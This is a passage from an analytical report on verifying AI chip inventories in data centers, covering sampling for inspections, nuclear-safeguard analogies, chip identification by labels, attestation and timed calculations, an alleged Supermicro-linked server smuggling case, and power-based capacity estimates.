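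This matters most when a hall is close to a threshold. The example hall is 1% below the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s that Miotti and colleagues proposed. Replacing the H100s in 11 servers with B200s would put it above the limit. A sample of 57 servers has a 40% chance of including at least one of those 11, and raising the chance to 95% would take a sample of about 297.

Undeclared servers are even harder to detect, because a sample drawn from the declared inventory can't include them. Baker therefore separates two kinds of inspection. Inspectors look for missing chips by picking identifiers from the inventory and asking to see those chips. They look for undeclared chips by counting what is in the server rooms and checking the identifiers of chips they select there.

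Inspectors need to check both the declared servers and whether there are undeclared ones. In the example hall, they could number every rack position, including those the operator describes as empty or as holding network equipment, and draw a second random sample from these positions. The same formula applies, with N now the number of positions. This sample bounds the number of undeclared servers only in the rooms that the inspectors may enter.

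During the count, inspectors will miss a server that moves from an uncounted room to a counted one, and they may count a server twice if it moves the other way. Baker would have inspectors watch the exits and check whatever leaves a room they haven't yet inspected. An operator could also agree to move nothing until the count is over, which is easier to accept if the count takes one day rather than 23.

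### How nuclear inspectors count

Nuclear safeguards also start from a declaration. States without nuclear weapons report the amount and location of their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check these reports by measuring material on site, verifying the layout of buildings and using surveillance equipment. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Baker estimates that its inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year during physical inventories, assuming 250 items at each of 560 facilities.

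How much the agency checks depends on what it already knows about a state. If it concludes that a state has no secret nuclear facilities, it accepts a lower chance of detection at the declared ones, inspects less often and analyses fewer samples. In a data hall, accepting a 50% chance of finding at least one of 63 false servers, instead of a 95% chance, would reduce the sample from 57 servers to 14.

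Inspectors also use seals to avoid repeating old counts. In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA checked about 25,000 seals for tampering. An intact seal on a container shows that nobody has opened it since the last inspection, so inspectors don't have to measure its contents again. Inspectors could seal racks of chips in the same way, although the operator would have to break a seal to replace a failed chip.

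American and Soviet inspectors monitored missile production continuously under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Similar monitoring at the doors of a data hall would keep a count valid between visits.

Many states have agreed to admit IAEA inspectors to declared facilities on two hours' notice instead of 24, which leaves operators less time to rearrange anything. Baker also suggests adapting an IAEA practice by requiring data centers to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them. Otherwise, an operator asked to produce a particular chip could claim to have just shipped it elsewhere.

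Chips are in some ways easier to count than nuclear material, because they are separate objects with their own serial numbers. A nuclear facility may hold powder, pellets and scrap, which inspectors have to weigh and analyse. But uranium and plutonium emit radiation that instruments can detect. Chips have no comparable signature, so an inspector can't confirm that a box contains H100s by holding a detector next to it.

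The history of nuclear inspections supports counting chips at declared sites. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The serious failures involved facilities that states had not declared. The inspections may have deterred cheating, or states that wanted to cheat may have done so elsewhere. Either way, the record is no reason to treat an accurate count of one hall as evidence about an operator's other sites.

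### Registries and random samples for AI chips

Inspectors use sampling to test an inventory list, so someone has to keep one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has only part of the information inspectors would need. Avellar and Grunewald point out that its records show the quantities shipped to a buyer over time, not what the buyer has now. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but a group of approved foreign data centers, called Data Center Validated End Users, must keep them and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty to other buyers. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but would reserve them for high-risk exports because of the labor involved.

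Scher and Thiergart propose registering the owner and location of every AI chip and having inspectors visit data centers to confirm that a random sample of the listed chips is present. They think governments could set this up in less than a year if it were treated as urgently as the United States treated terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, but they describe their estimates as quick and preliminary.

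Shavit calculates the sample size much as Baker does, but his inspectors would also read the sampled chips' logs. In his calculation, D is the number of chips that took part in a forbidden run, and he allows for the chance that a chip saved no trace of the run.

To have a 90% chance of catching a training run the size of GPT-3's, inspectors would have to check 243 chips a year if the owner had 1,000, and about 24,300 if the owner had 100,000. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, they would need to check only 60 of the 100,000, because so many chips would have taken part. These numbers apply only to chips that keep logs.

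The treaty by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first, which would make a full count practical. At 45 minutes per server, two resident inspectors could open every server in the example hall in just under six months, and the operator would have to take only one server out of service at a time.

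## Establishing what each device is

Opening 57 servers and comparing their contents with the declared inventory gives 95% confidence only if the inspectors can identify the chips inside. An H100 and an H20 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation and go into eight-chip servers, but the H100 is 6.7 times as fast. If someone has swapped their labels, inspectors who rely on labels will find that every server matches the inventory, no matter how many they open.

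### Five kinds of evidence

The table lists five ways to identify a chip, from the easiest to falsify to the hardest.

| Evidence | What it shows | Access it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on the box and the server case | Which product the maker packed | A view of the outside | Anyone can print or move a label |
| Serial numbers printed on the circuit boards | Which unit the maker built, once matched with its records | A server that is switched off and open | Someone can copy a number or move the marked part |
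| Model name and identifier read through software | Which chip the server's software recognises | A running server and a login | The operator controls the software |
| Attestation with a key held in the chip | That the chip with that key has just answered | A running server and the maker's certificates | Someone may have stolen the key, the maker may be dishonest, or the answer may come from a chip elsewhere |
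| A short timed calculation | That the device is at least this fast | A running server, free of other work for a few minutes | Other hardware may have done the work, or the operator may have slowed the chip |

Evidence improves most when inspectors require the device to run. They can read a label or board number on a server that has no working chip, but only a working device can respond to a software query, sign a message or perform multiplications.

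Nvidia's management software reads each chip's model name, serial number and unique identifier, so inspectors can list all eight chips in a server within seconds and without opening it. But the readings pass through software that the operator installed and may have altered. Inspectors could instead start the server from their own disk, but a host worried about its secrets would then want to wipe the server and examine the disk first, which would slow the check.

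### Attestation

In attestation, a chip proves its identity cryptographically. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. The number is new each time, so an earlier signature can't be reused. Nvidia has built such keys into its data-center chips since the H100, so inspectors need other evidence for older chips.

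A valid signature shows that the chip with that key produced it, but not that this chip is the one in front of the inspector. The server could have forwarded the inspector's request to a chip in another building. Disconnecting the server from its network during the check prevents this.

Attestation also requires inspectors to trust the manufacturer, which is a serious problem between rival states. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring AI hardware under an arms-control agreement, argues that rivals are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even their own. It treats any processor that a state didn't make itself as untrustworthy, even after inspection. It advises against relying on signing keys, tamper-evident seals or physical fingerprints (tiny manufacturing differences that distinguish one chip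 from another) alone. It makes guards, cameras and control over who touches the equipment a precondition.

How far this objection applies depends on who is inspecting whom. American inspectors checking Nvidia chips in a Chinese hall could get certificates from a company in their own country. If the hall held Huawei chips, the certificates would come from a company in the host's country, and the host could press it to issue certificates that matched the declaration. Chinese inspectors in an American hall full of Nvidia chips would have the same difficulty. The draft also addresses a harder task, proving over months what chips have computed. An inspector who only wants to know a chip's model can stand beside the server for the few minutes the check takes.

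### Timing a calculation

A timed calculation requires no records or keys. Inspectors choose two large tables of random numbers (matrices) on the spot and have the chip multiply them. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations. For n = 16,384, that is 8.8 × 10^12 operations, so a thousand multiplications take 8.8 × 10^15. Dividing this by a chip's peak speed gives the shortest time the chip could take.

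| Chip | 16-bit peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Shortest time for 1,000 multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 59 seconds |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 28 seconds |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | 989 | 8.9 seconds |
| Nvidia B200 (eight-chip server) | 2,250 | 3.9 seconds |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 2.2 seconds |

Real chips take longer, because they don't sustain their peak speed. If a device finishes in 12 seconds, it has averaged 7.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so it can't be an H20 or an A100. It may be an H100 running at 74% of its peak, or a B200 or a Rubin that the operator has set to run slowly.

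The test therefore puts a lower limit on a chip's speed but no upper limit. That is enough to check whether declared chips are fake or slower than the list claims. But an inspector estimating the largest training run a hall could complete has more reason to worry about chips that are faster than declared. Attestation is better evidence for those, because slowing a chip doesn't change its key.

Comparing two measurements from the same device can partly make up for this weakness. A Rubin's 8-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed, instead of the usual double, and it would keep that ratio if the operator slowed both formats equally. Memory speed is useful too. An H20 reads its memory faster than an H100, so a device that exceeds the H100's memory speed can't be a slowed H100, though it could be a slowed H200, whose memory is faster than either.

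Inspectors also need to know that the device being tested did the work. They can disconnect the server from the network and test all eight chips at once, so that one chip's work can't be passed to another. They can check the answers on a laptop without repeating the calculation. If C is supposed to be the product of n × n matrices A and B, they pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 6n² operations, or 1.6 × 10^9. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ by more than rounding error.

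### What a serial number adds

Counting gives inspectors the number of chips. With a chip's serial number, they can also ask the maker which model it is, who bought it and when it was shipped. They can then check the buyer's name against the operator's account of its purchases.

The shipping date limits the time factor, because a chip can't have worked in the hall before it left the factory. If the maker's records show that 2,000 of the example hall's 10,000 H100s shipped 45 days before the visit, the hall's theoretical maximum over the previous 90 days falls by 10%, from 7.7 × 10^25 to 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

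A computer can also check the serial numbers for duplicates in seconds, both within a hall's list and across lists from different halls, before anyone travels. If the same number appears in two halls, at least one entry is false. A made-up number is just as easy to catch, because the manufacturer has no record of it.

Neither check catches a genuine number on the wrong device. If someone moves the label from an H100 server to an empty case, the number still matches the maker's records and appears only once, as long as the real server stays hidden. The records also usually end with the maker's customer, so if that customer resold the server, the inspectors learn whom to ask next but not who owns it now.

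### The Supermicro-linked case

A criminal case in New York concerns labels used in this way on a very large scale. The main account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026). Prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China without export licences: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but what follows is the prosecutors' allegations, which no court has tested at trial.

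Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer between 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their final user. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth from late April to mid-May 2025. The servers held Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips.

As the orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits. The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. It also alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data-center space for its purchases.

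To satisfy the auditors, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas of the manufacturer's servers where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. The manufacturer audited one rented warehouse in August 2025 and found replicas on display. Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared in December 2025, when the US Commerce Department came to check that the buyer still had the exported servers. Before that visit, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial number stickers, and put them back into the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

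Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, but they don't say whether the Commerce officers believed what they saw or where the stickers came from. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that workers took the stickers from the real servers. If so, the numbers would have matched the manufacturer's records, and a search for duplicates would have found none.

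Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to start on 2 November 2026, but the court has reportedly moved it to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang remains a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive has said that the individuals deceived the company, which has cut ties with all three.

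The alleged deception depended on the inspection taking place in a warehouse. Nobody expects a boxed server to run, so the auditors had a reason to accept labels. In a working hall, inspectors can pick a server and ask to see it run a calculation, which a replica could not do. The case is therefore strong evidence against identifying stored equipment by its labels, but weaker evidence that the same trick would work in a hall like the one in the example.

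Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies the buyer as a Bangkok company called OBON. Officials later said Nvidia should have noticed the simpler warning sign that OBON lacked the roughly 100 MW of data-center space its purchases needed. That is about ten times what the example hall's 10,000 H100s draw. All the AI data centers running in Thailand amount to only a few hundred megawatts, so a new 100 MW site would have been hard to miss. Nvidia replied that a startup's plans for growth in a friendly country are "not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that servers can help a startup raise money for data-center space.

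In its reply, Nvidia explains why a buyer might own servers before it has anywhere to run them, but not where such a buyer keeps several thousand servers in the meantime. Only an inspection that went beyond labels could have settled that. The alleged false leases also suggest that someone had already asked about capacity and accepted paperwork as the answer.

### Identification from a distance

In two cases from late 2026, investigators used identifiers to determine what hardware was in use, and neither case required permission to enter a data center.

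On 27 November, Bloomberg reported that a data center in Shanghai had installed a system made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia chips into servers. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) describes it as a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips that American rules bar from China. Bloomberg had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later, Gigabyte matched the numbers with its own records and traced the equipment to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

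The serial numbers identified the maker, the first buyer and the approximate date of sale, but not how the rack got to Shanghai. Gigabyte says it doesn't know how the rack got there, and it has not named the customer. It had required customers to promise in writing not to divert servers. A serial number in a document is weaker evidence than one on a machine, because it proves only that someone wrote it down.

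Even so, the date limits how much computation the rack could have done. Suppose Gigabyte shipped it on 1 October 2025 and it ran at its 16-bit peak speed from that day until the end of November 2026. It would have performed about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. At its 8-bit peak speed, the maximum would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

The other case involved identifiers that chips reported through software. In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring pages that operators had left open to the internet. Liu linked the pages to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* explains that the data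 came from DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool that operators use to monitor the health of their chips and that doesn't always require a password.

*Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Lava counted 4,724 Nvidia chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. The exposed monitoring pages gave each chip's exact model name and a unique identifier. Of these chips, 374 were from the Blackwell generation, and about 86% of those were in groups of eight, as they would be in AI servers. The 32 B300s among the Blackwells would fill four such servers and count as about 73 H100-equivalents, more than four times the monitoring threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

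Software identifiers are easy to falsify, but these operators probably didn't know anyone was looking and so had little reason to do it. The same data would deserve less trust during an announced inspection. The main uncertainty in Lava's finding is where the hardware is. Lava warned that locating an internet address "is not definitive", because traffic can pass through China on its way to hardware somewhere else. An address on a carrier's network may also belong to one of the carrier's customers. Lava also warned that its finding doesn't establish a breach of export controls.

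Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) identified chips without any identifier, using traces the hardware left in the published parameters of AI models. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, so the pattern of numbers depends on how many cores it has. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), an H100 or H200 has 132 of these cores, a B200 or B300 has 148, and the versions in GB200 and GB300 products have 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original pattern, and the researchers searched for the configuration that reproduced those traces.

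They concluded that four Chinese companies had created six recent models on Blackwell chips. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that the method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. That is a good record, but it is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. The method can distinguish a B200 in an eight-chip server from the slightly faster version in a rack, but it can't distinguish the H800, H100 and H200 from one another.

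The pattern also identifies only the chips that created the starting numbers. The researchers infer that the same kind of chip did the training, which is likely but not certain. According to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), they don't claim to know where the chips were, and they found one alternative explanation, specially configured AMD hardware, which they ruled out for one model and consider very unlikely for the other five. An inspector can use the method to test a declaration. If an operator lists only Hopper chips but publishes a model with a Blackwell pattern, the operator has probably used unlisted chips, perhaps by renting them abroad.

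### Unmarked and relabelled chips

Some chips in a real hall will have no readable serial number. A technician may have replaced a board, or a label may have come off in the heat. An altered number is harder to explain innocently. In either case, the inspectors don't know the model, and until they do, the honest estimate is a range. If the identified chips have a combined speed K and m chips are unidentified, the hall's speed lies between:

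**K + m × (speed of the slowest candidate) and K + m × (speed of the fastest candidate)**

Suppose inspectors in the example hall confirm 9,000 H100s but can't identify the other 1,000 chips, 10% of the total. The table shows how the hall's computing capacity depends on what those chips are.

| The 1,000 unidentified chips | Hall's 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | Hall's 8-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 90 days at peak, 16-bit (FLOP) | 90 days at peak, 8-bit (FLOP) |
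|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 9.05 × 10^18 | 1.81 × 10^19 | 7.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| H100, as declared | 9.89 × 10^18 | 1.98 × 10^19 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| B200 | 1.12 × 10^19 | 2.23 × 10^19 | 8.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Rubin | 1.29 × 10^19 | 3.53 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

The hall could be anywhere from 8.5% slower than declared, if the unidentified chips are the slowest candidate, to 30% faster in 16-bit and 78% faster in 8-bit, if they are the fastest. Inspectors who assume that unmarked chips are the same as their neighbours are therefore more likely to make a large underestimate than a large overestimate.

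Ruling out candidates narrows the range quickly. A Rubin reportedly draws more than twice as much power as an H100, so a server with the power supplies and cooling of an H100 server is very unlikely to be able to run eight Rubins. Excluding Rubin lowers the upper end of the 8-bit range from 78% to 13% above the declared speed. A timed calculation can then exclude the H20 at the lower end. If the unidentified chips have working keys and the inspectors trust the maker, attestation can identify the chips and eliminate the range.

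Relabelled chips are harder to handle because inspectors don't know which ones to treat as unidentified. They have to test a random sample with something stronger than label reading, such as attestation. If 57 servers pass attestation, just over 60 of the remaining servers may still contain something other than H100s. Treating the roughly 500 chips in those servers as unidentified gives a range half as wide as the one in the table. But if the inspectors only read the labels in those 57 servers, they learn nothing about relabelling, and in principle any chip in the hall could be relabelled. Relabelling could hide a large difference in speed, since a hall of 10,000 B200s is 15 times as fast as a hall of 10,000 H20s.

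Inspectors and hosts also need to agree in advance what happens when an identifier doesn't match. *A system overview* points out that a mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a fault. The checks deter nobody if the host can dismiss every mismatch as a fault, but the agreement soon collapses if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation. If a serial number is missing, inspectors could first check the operator's repair records, then use attestation or a timed test, and leave the chip in the unidentified group if none of these settles the question.

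How much effort identification deserves depends on the limit. At 50% utilisation in 16-bit, the example hall needs 18 to 26 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, depending on what the 1,000 unidentified chips are, so their identity hardly affects whether such a run is credible. But under the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s that Miotti and colleagues proposed, the hall complies if those chips are H20s or H100s and breaks the limit if they are B200s.

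## Power and cooling as an independent estimate

Chips turn electricity into heat, so a hall's power supply and cooling equipment limit how many chips it can run. Inspectors can use this limit to check a declared inventory without opening servers or trusting labels. The limit also covers rooms they haven't entered, provided those rooms share the same supply.

Operators can't exceed the power limit for long. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta plans and manages power at one of its data centers. A panel that feeds a group of racks may tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes, but at 40% it cuts off within a minute. A main switchboard may cut off within a minute at only 15%. A training run lasts weeks, so overloads this short add almost nothing to its total compute.

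### From megawatts to chips

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so eight of them use up to 5.6 kW. But Nvidia gives the maximum for its eight-chip H100 server as about 10.2 kW, because the rest of the server needs power too. Epoch AI calls the ratio between these two figures, here 1.82, the server overhead. It then adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers, and calls this factor of 1.14 the IT overhead. An inspector who knows the number of chips can calculate the power they need:

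**IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead**

An inspector who knows the power can calculate the number of chips:

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)**

Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for Nvidia's chips from datasheets. For other makers' servers, it replaces both overheads with a single factor of 1.74, derived from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. The two overheads for the H100 multiply to 2.08. If a hall of TPUs or Ascends had overheads that high, an inspector using 1.74 would overestimate the number of chips by 19%.

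Cooling and electrical losses come on top of IT power. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of a building's total power to its IT power:

**facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large data centers, and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence. It uses the peak because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Google's average PUE across its sites in 2025 was 1.09.

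The table applies these steps to the example hall.

| What the figure includes | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The H100s alone | 10,000 × 700 W | 7.0 MW |
| Complete servers | 1,250 × 10.2 kW | 12.8 MW |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | × 1.14 | 14.5 MW |
| The whole building | × 1.4 | 20.3 MW |

The hall has 20 MW of IT power, so about 5.5 MW is spare. Each additional H100 needs 1.45 kW, including its share of the server and the network, so the spare capacity could power about 3,800 more. At 50% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, those chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about two months.

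This result holds only if the 20 MW is IT power. If it were the power for the whole building, the declared chips would already need all of it. Inspectors therefore have to ask whether a quoted figure covers IT power or the whole building.

Published estimates for the H100 also differ in what they include. Scher and Thiergart estimate about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 13 MW for the example hall. Their estimate covers the servers but not the separate network and storage equipment. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes an older method, gives 14.5 MW for 10,000 H100s. This equals the IT power in the table, but the older method treats it as the power for the whole building, because its factor of 1.14 is a PUE, not an IT overhead.

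### Rated power and real power

Servers rarely draw the maximum power their manufacturers specify. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk et al., 2024) reports measurements from an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The table gives the server's median power for each task and what 1,250 such servers would draw.

| What the server was doing | One server | 1,250 servers |
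|---|---|---|
| Nothing (idle) | 1.86 kW | 2.3 MW |
| Training an image classifier, 512 images at a time | 4.68 kW | 5.9 MW |
| Training the same classifier, 4,096 images at a time | 6.26 kW | 7.8 MW |
| Training a language model to answer questions about images | 7.92 kW | 9.9 MW |
| Stress test of all its processors | 8.43 kW | 10.5 MW |
| Maker's rating | 10.2 kW | 12.8 MW |

The server never drew more than 8.48 kW, even in the stress test. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined these measurements with data from training runs on many servers and found that demanding runs drew no more than 76% of the rated power on average. Predictions based on the rating were wrong by 27–37%, compared with 11% for a model fitted to the measurements.

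The estimate of 3,800 extra H100s is therefore not a hard limit. If every server drew 7.92 kW, as in the language-model run, the 20 MW supply could power about 17,700 H100s, or 7,700 more than declared. Koopmanschap and Barten's rougher estimate of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s is lower than Epoch AI's because it is close to what the servers draw while training, before adding the network.

However, an operator who planned for average power would have trouble with peaks. A study of language models in cloud data centers by Patel and colleagues, cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), found only about 3% spare power capacity during training, compared with 21% when running finished models. Training leaves less spare capacity because thousands of chips reach their peaks together.

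Operators can also set each chip to use less power, which lowers the peaks as well. Meta did this with B200 chips under a 150 MW budget. According to Ardestani and colleagues, that budget could support 74,000 chips at their full 1,200 watts or 86,000 at 960 watts, and Meta installed about 83,000 because of other constraints. An inspector using Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 would have calculated about 72,000, so the real number was about 15% higher.

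Meta expected 16% more chips to raise the cluster's training throughput by only 11%, because each chip trains slightly more slowly at 960 watts. In Meta's simulations, the gain shrank when the power limit per chip was much lower. Power therefore limits a hall's total speed more tightly than it limits the number of chips. Nvidia claims that similar settings allow up to 30% more chips on the same power, but this is a vendor's figure for a planned 500 MW site.

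### Supplied capacity and measured draw

An inspector who wants an upper limit should start from the supplied capacity, because measured draw leaves out chips that are switched off during the visit but could run the next day. Dividing the example hall's idle draw of 2.3 MW by one server's rated power would give about 230 servers instead of 1,250. Measuring during a training run would still give only about 970.

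But supplied capacity can be misleading too, because data centers install more than they expect to use. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* describes a rack of four H100 servers that draws up to 40.8 kW. The recommended design uses three circuits of 21.8 kW each, so that the servers keep running if one fails. The circuits total 65.4 kW per rack, or 20.5 MW across the example hall's 313 racks. An inspector could easily mistake that total for confirmation of the 20 MW supply, though the circuits serve only 12.8 MW of servers.

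The newer racks have the same kind of reserve. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to its GB200 rack, lists eight 33 kW power units in a rack that draws about 120 kW. An operator willing to risk an interruption could use such reserves, so they count toward the theoretical maximum. They don't count toward the plausible maximum, because a single failure can stop a job running on thousands of chips.

A facility may also have power sources besides its grid connection. At Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although xAI had been offered permits for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. xAI later removed the extra turbines. An inspector who had checked only the utility's contract would have missed the electricity from the turbines.

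Inspectors also need to choose where to measure power. Chips report their own power use, with an error of about 5% according to Nvidia's documentation, but those readings pass through the operator's software. Meta found that readings from the power supplies in its racks were consistently too high, and corrected them using sensors on the panels that feed several racks. A meter on such a panel also covers any unlisted equipment on the same circuits.

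### Rack power density

Rack power density is the power that one rack draws or can receive. An inspector can use it to learn something about the chips inside before anyone opens a server. In the table of rack types, the Meta figures are planning budgets, and the others are makers' ratings or estimates. The upper end of the GB200 range comes from Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72*, the GB300 figure from *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026), and the figure for Vera Rubin, the rack that holds Rubin chips, from Nvidia.

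| Rack | AI chips | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two H100 servers (Meta) | 16 | 17.7 kW | 16 |
| Four H100 servers | 32 | 40.8 kW | 32 |
| Five H100 servers (Brookhaven) | 40 | 51 kW | 40 |
| Meta's half-size GB200 rack | 36 | 49.6 kW | 91 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 120–135 kW | 182 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 135 kW | 182 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 227 kW | 637 |

High power density in a rack is strong evidence of newer chips. An operator would need twelve H100 servers in one rack to reach 120 kW, and Nvidia advises against more than four because of the heat. Brookhaven uses five, and Latif and colleagues think its power supply could support a sixth, but six would draw only about 61 kW. If a rack declared to hold H100s draws 120 kW, the declaration is almost certainly wrong.

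A low power density is weaker evidence. Brookhaven's rack of five H100 servers and Meta's GB200 rack both use about 50 kW, yet the GB200 rack has more than twice the arithmetic speed. Meta put half as many chips in each rack as Nvidia does and linked the racks in pairs. An idle or lightly loaded NVL72 may also draw no more power than a busy rack of older servers.

An air-cooled building can still hold chips that need liquid cooling. Meta installed B200 chips, which need liquid cooling at these power levels, in an air-cooled building that had no liquid supply of its own. It placed two cooling racks beside each rack of chips to pass the heat from the liquid to the air. An inspector would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of chilled-water pipes that the hall held only older chips.

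### Newer chips in the same power

The 20 MW supply could run fewer new chips than H100s, but the new chips would provide more compute. The table assumes that an operator refits the whole hall with one kind of chip. It uses the rack powers above (120 kW for the GB200) and an IT overhead of 1.14.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 20 MW | 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (FLOP/s) | Time to 10^26 FLOP at 8-bit peak |
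|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.45 kW | 13,750 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.7 × 10^19 | 43 days |
| B200 (GB200 NVL72) | 1.90 kW | 10,500 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 5.3 × 10^19 | 22 days |
| B300 (GB300 NVL72) | 2.14 kW | 9,300 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 25 days |
| Rubin | 3.59 kW | 5,500 | 2.2 × 10^19 | 9.7 × 10^19 | 12 days |

In 8-bit, replacing H100s with Rubins makes the hall 3.6 times as fast on the same electricity. In 16-bit, Rubins make it only 1.6 times as fast, and B200s would be faster than Rubins. The B200 row is somewhat uncertain. If a GB200 rack draws 132 kW, as Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 implies, the hall could hold about 9,500 B200s instead of 10,500.

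The spare 5.5 MW could therefore support more compute than 3,800 extra H100s would provide. It could power 21 Vera Rubin racks with about 1,500 chips. At 8-bit precision, these would count as 13,400 H100-equivalents, more than all 10,000 declared H100s. Nvidia describes the rack as in full production, so an inspector in late 2026 can't dismiss the possibility that undeclared racks are using the spare power.

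The layout of the supply may rule it out, though. If the spare power were spread evenly over the hall's 313 racks, each would get about 17 kW. That is enough for one more H100 server per rack, or 2,500 chips in total, but far too little for a Vera Rubin rack. Even Meta, which was trying to use all its power, found that an uneven layout left 5–10% of it stranded. Inspectors should therefore check how power is distributed as well as the building's total, looking for heavy cables and large panels that serve only a few rack positions.

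A fixed power limit also allows more compute over time, because chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend of work per watt growing about 1.6 times each year, while Epoch AI's older method uses 1.26 times. After three years, a building with the same power supply could compute about four times as fast at the higher rate and twice as fast at the lower. Any agreement that limits training by capping a site's electricity would therefore have to lower the cap regularly.

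### Estimating power from cooling equipment

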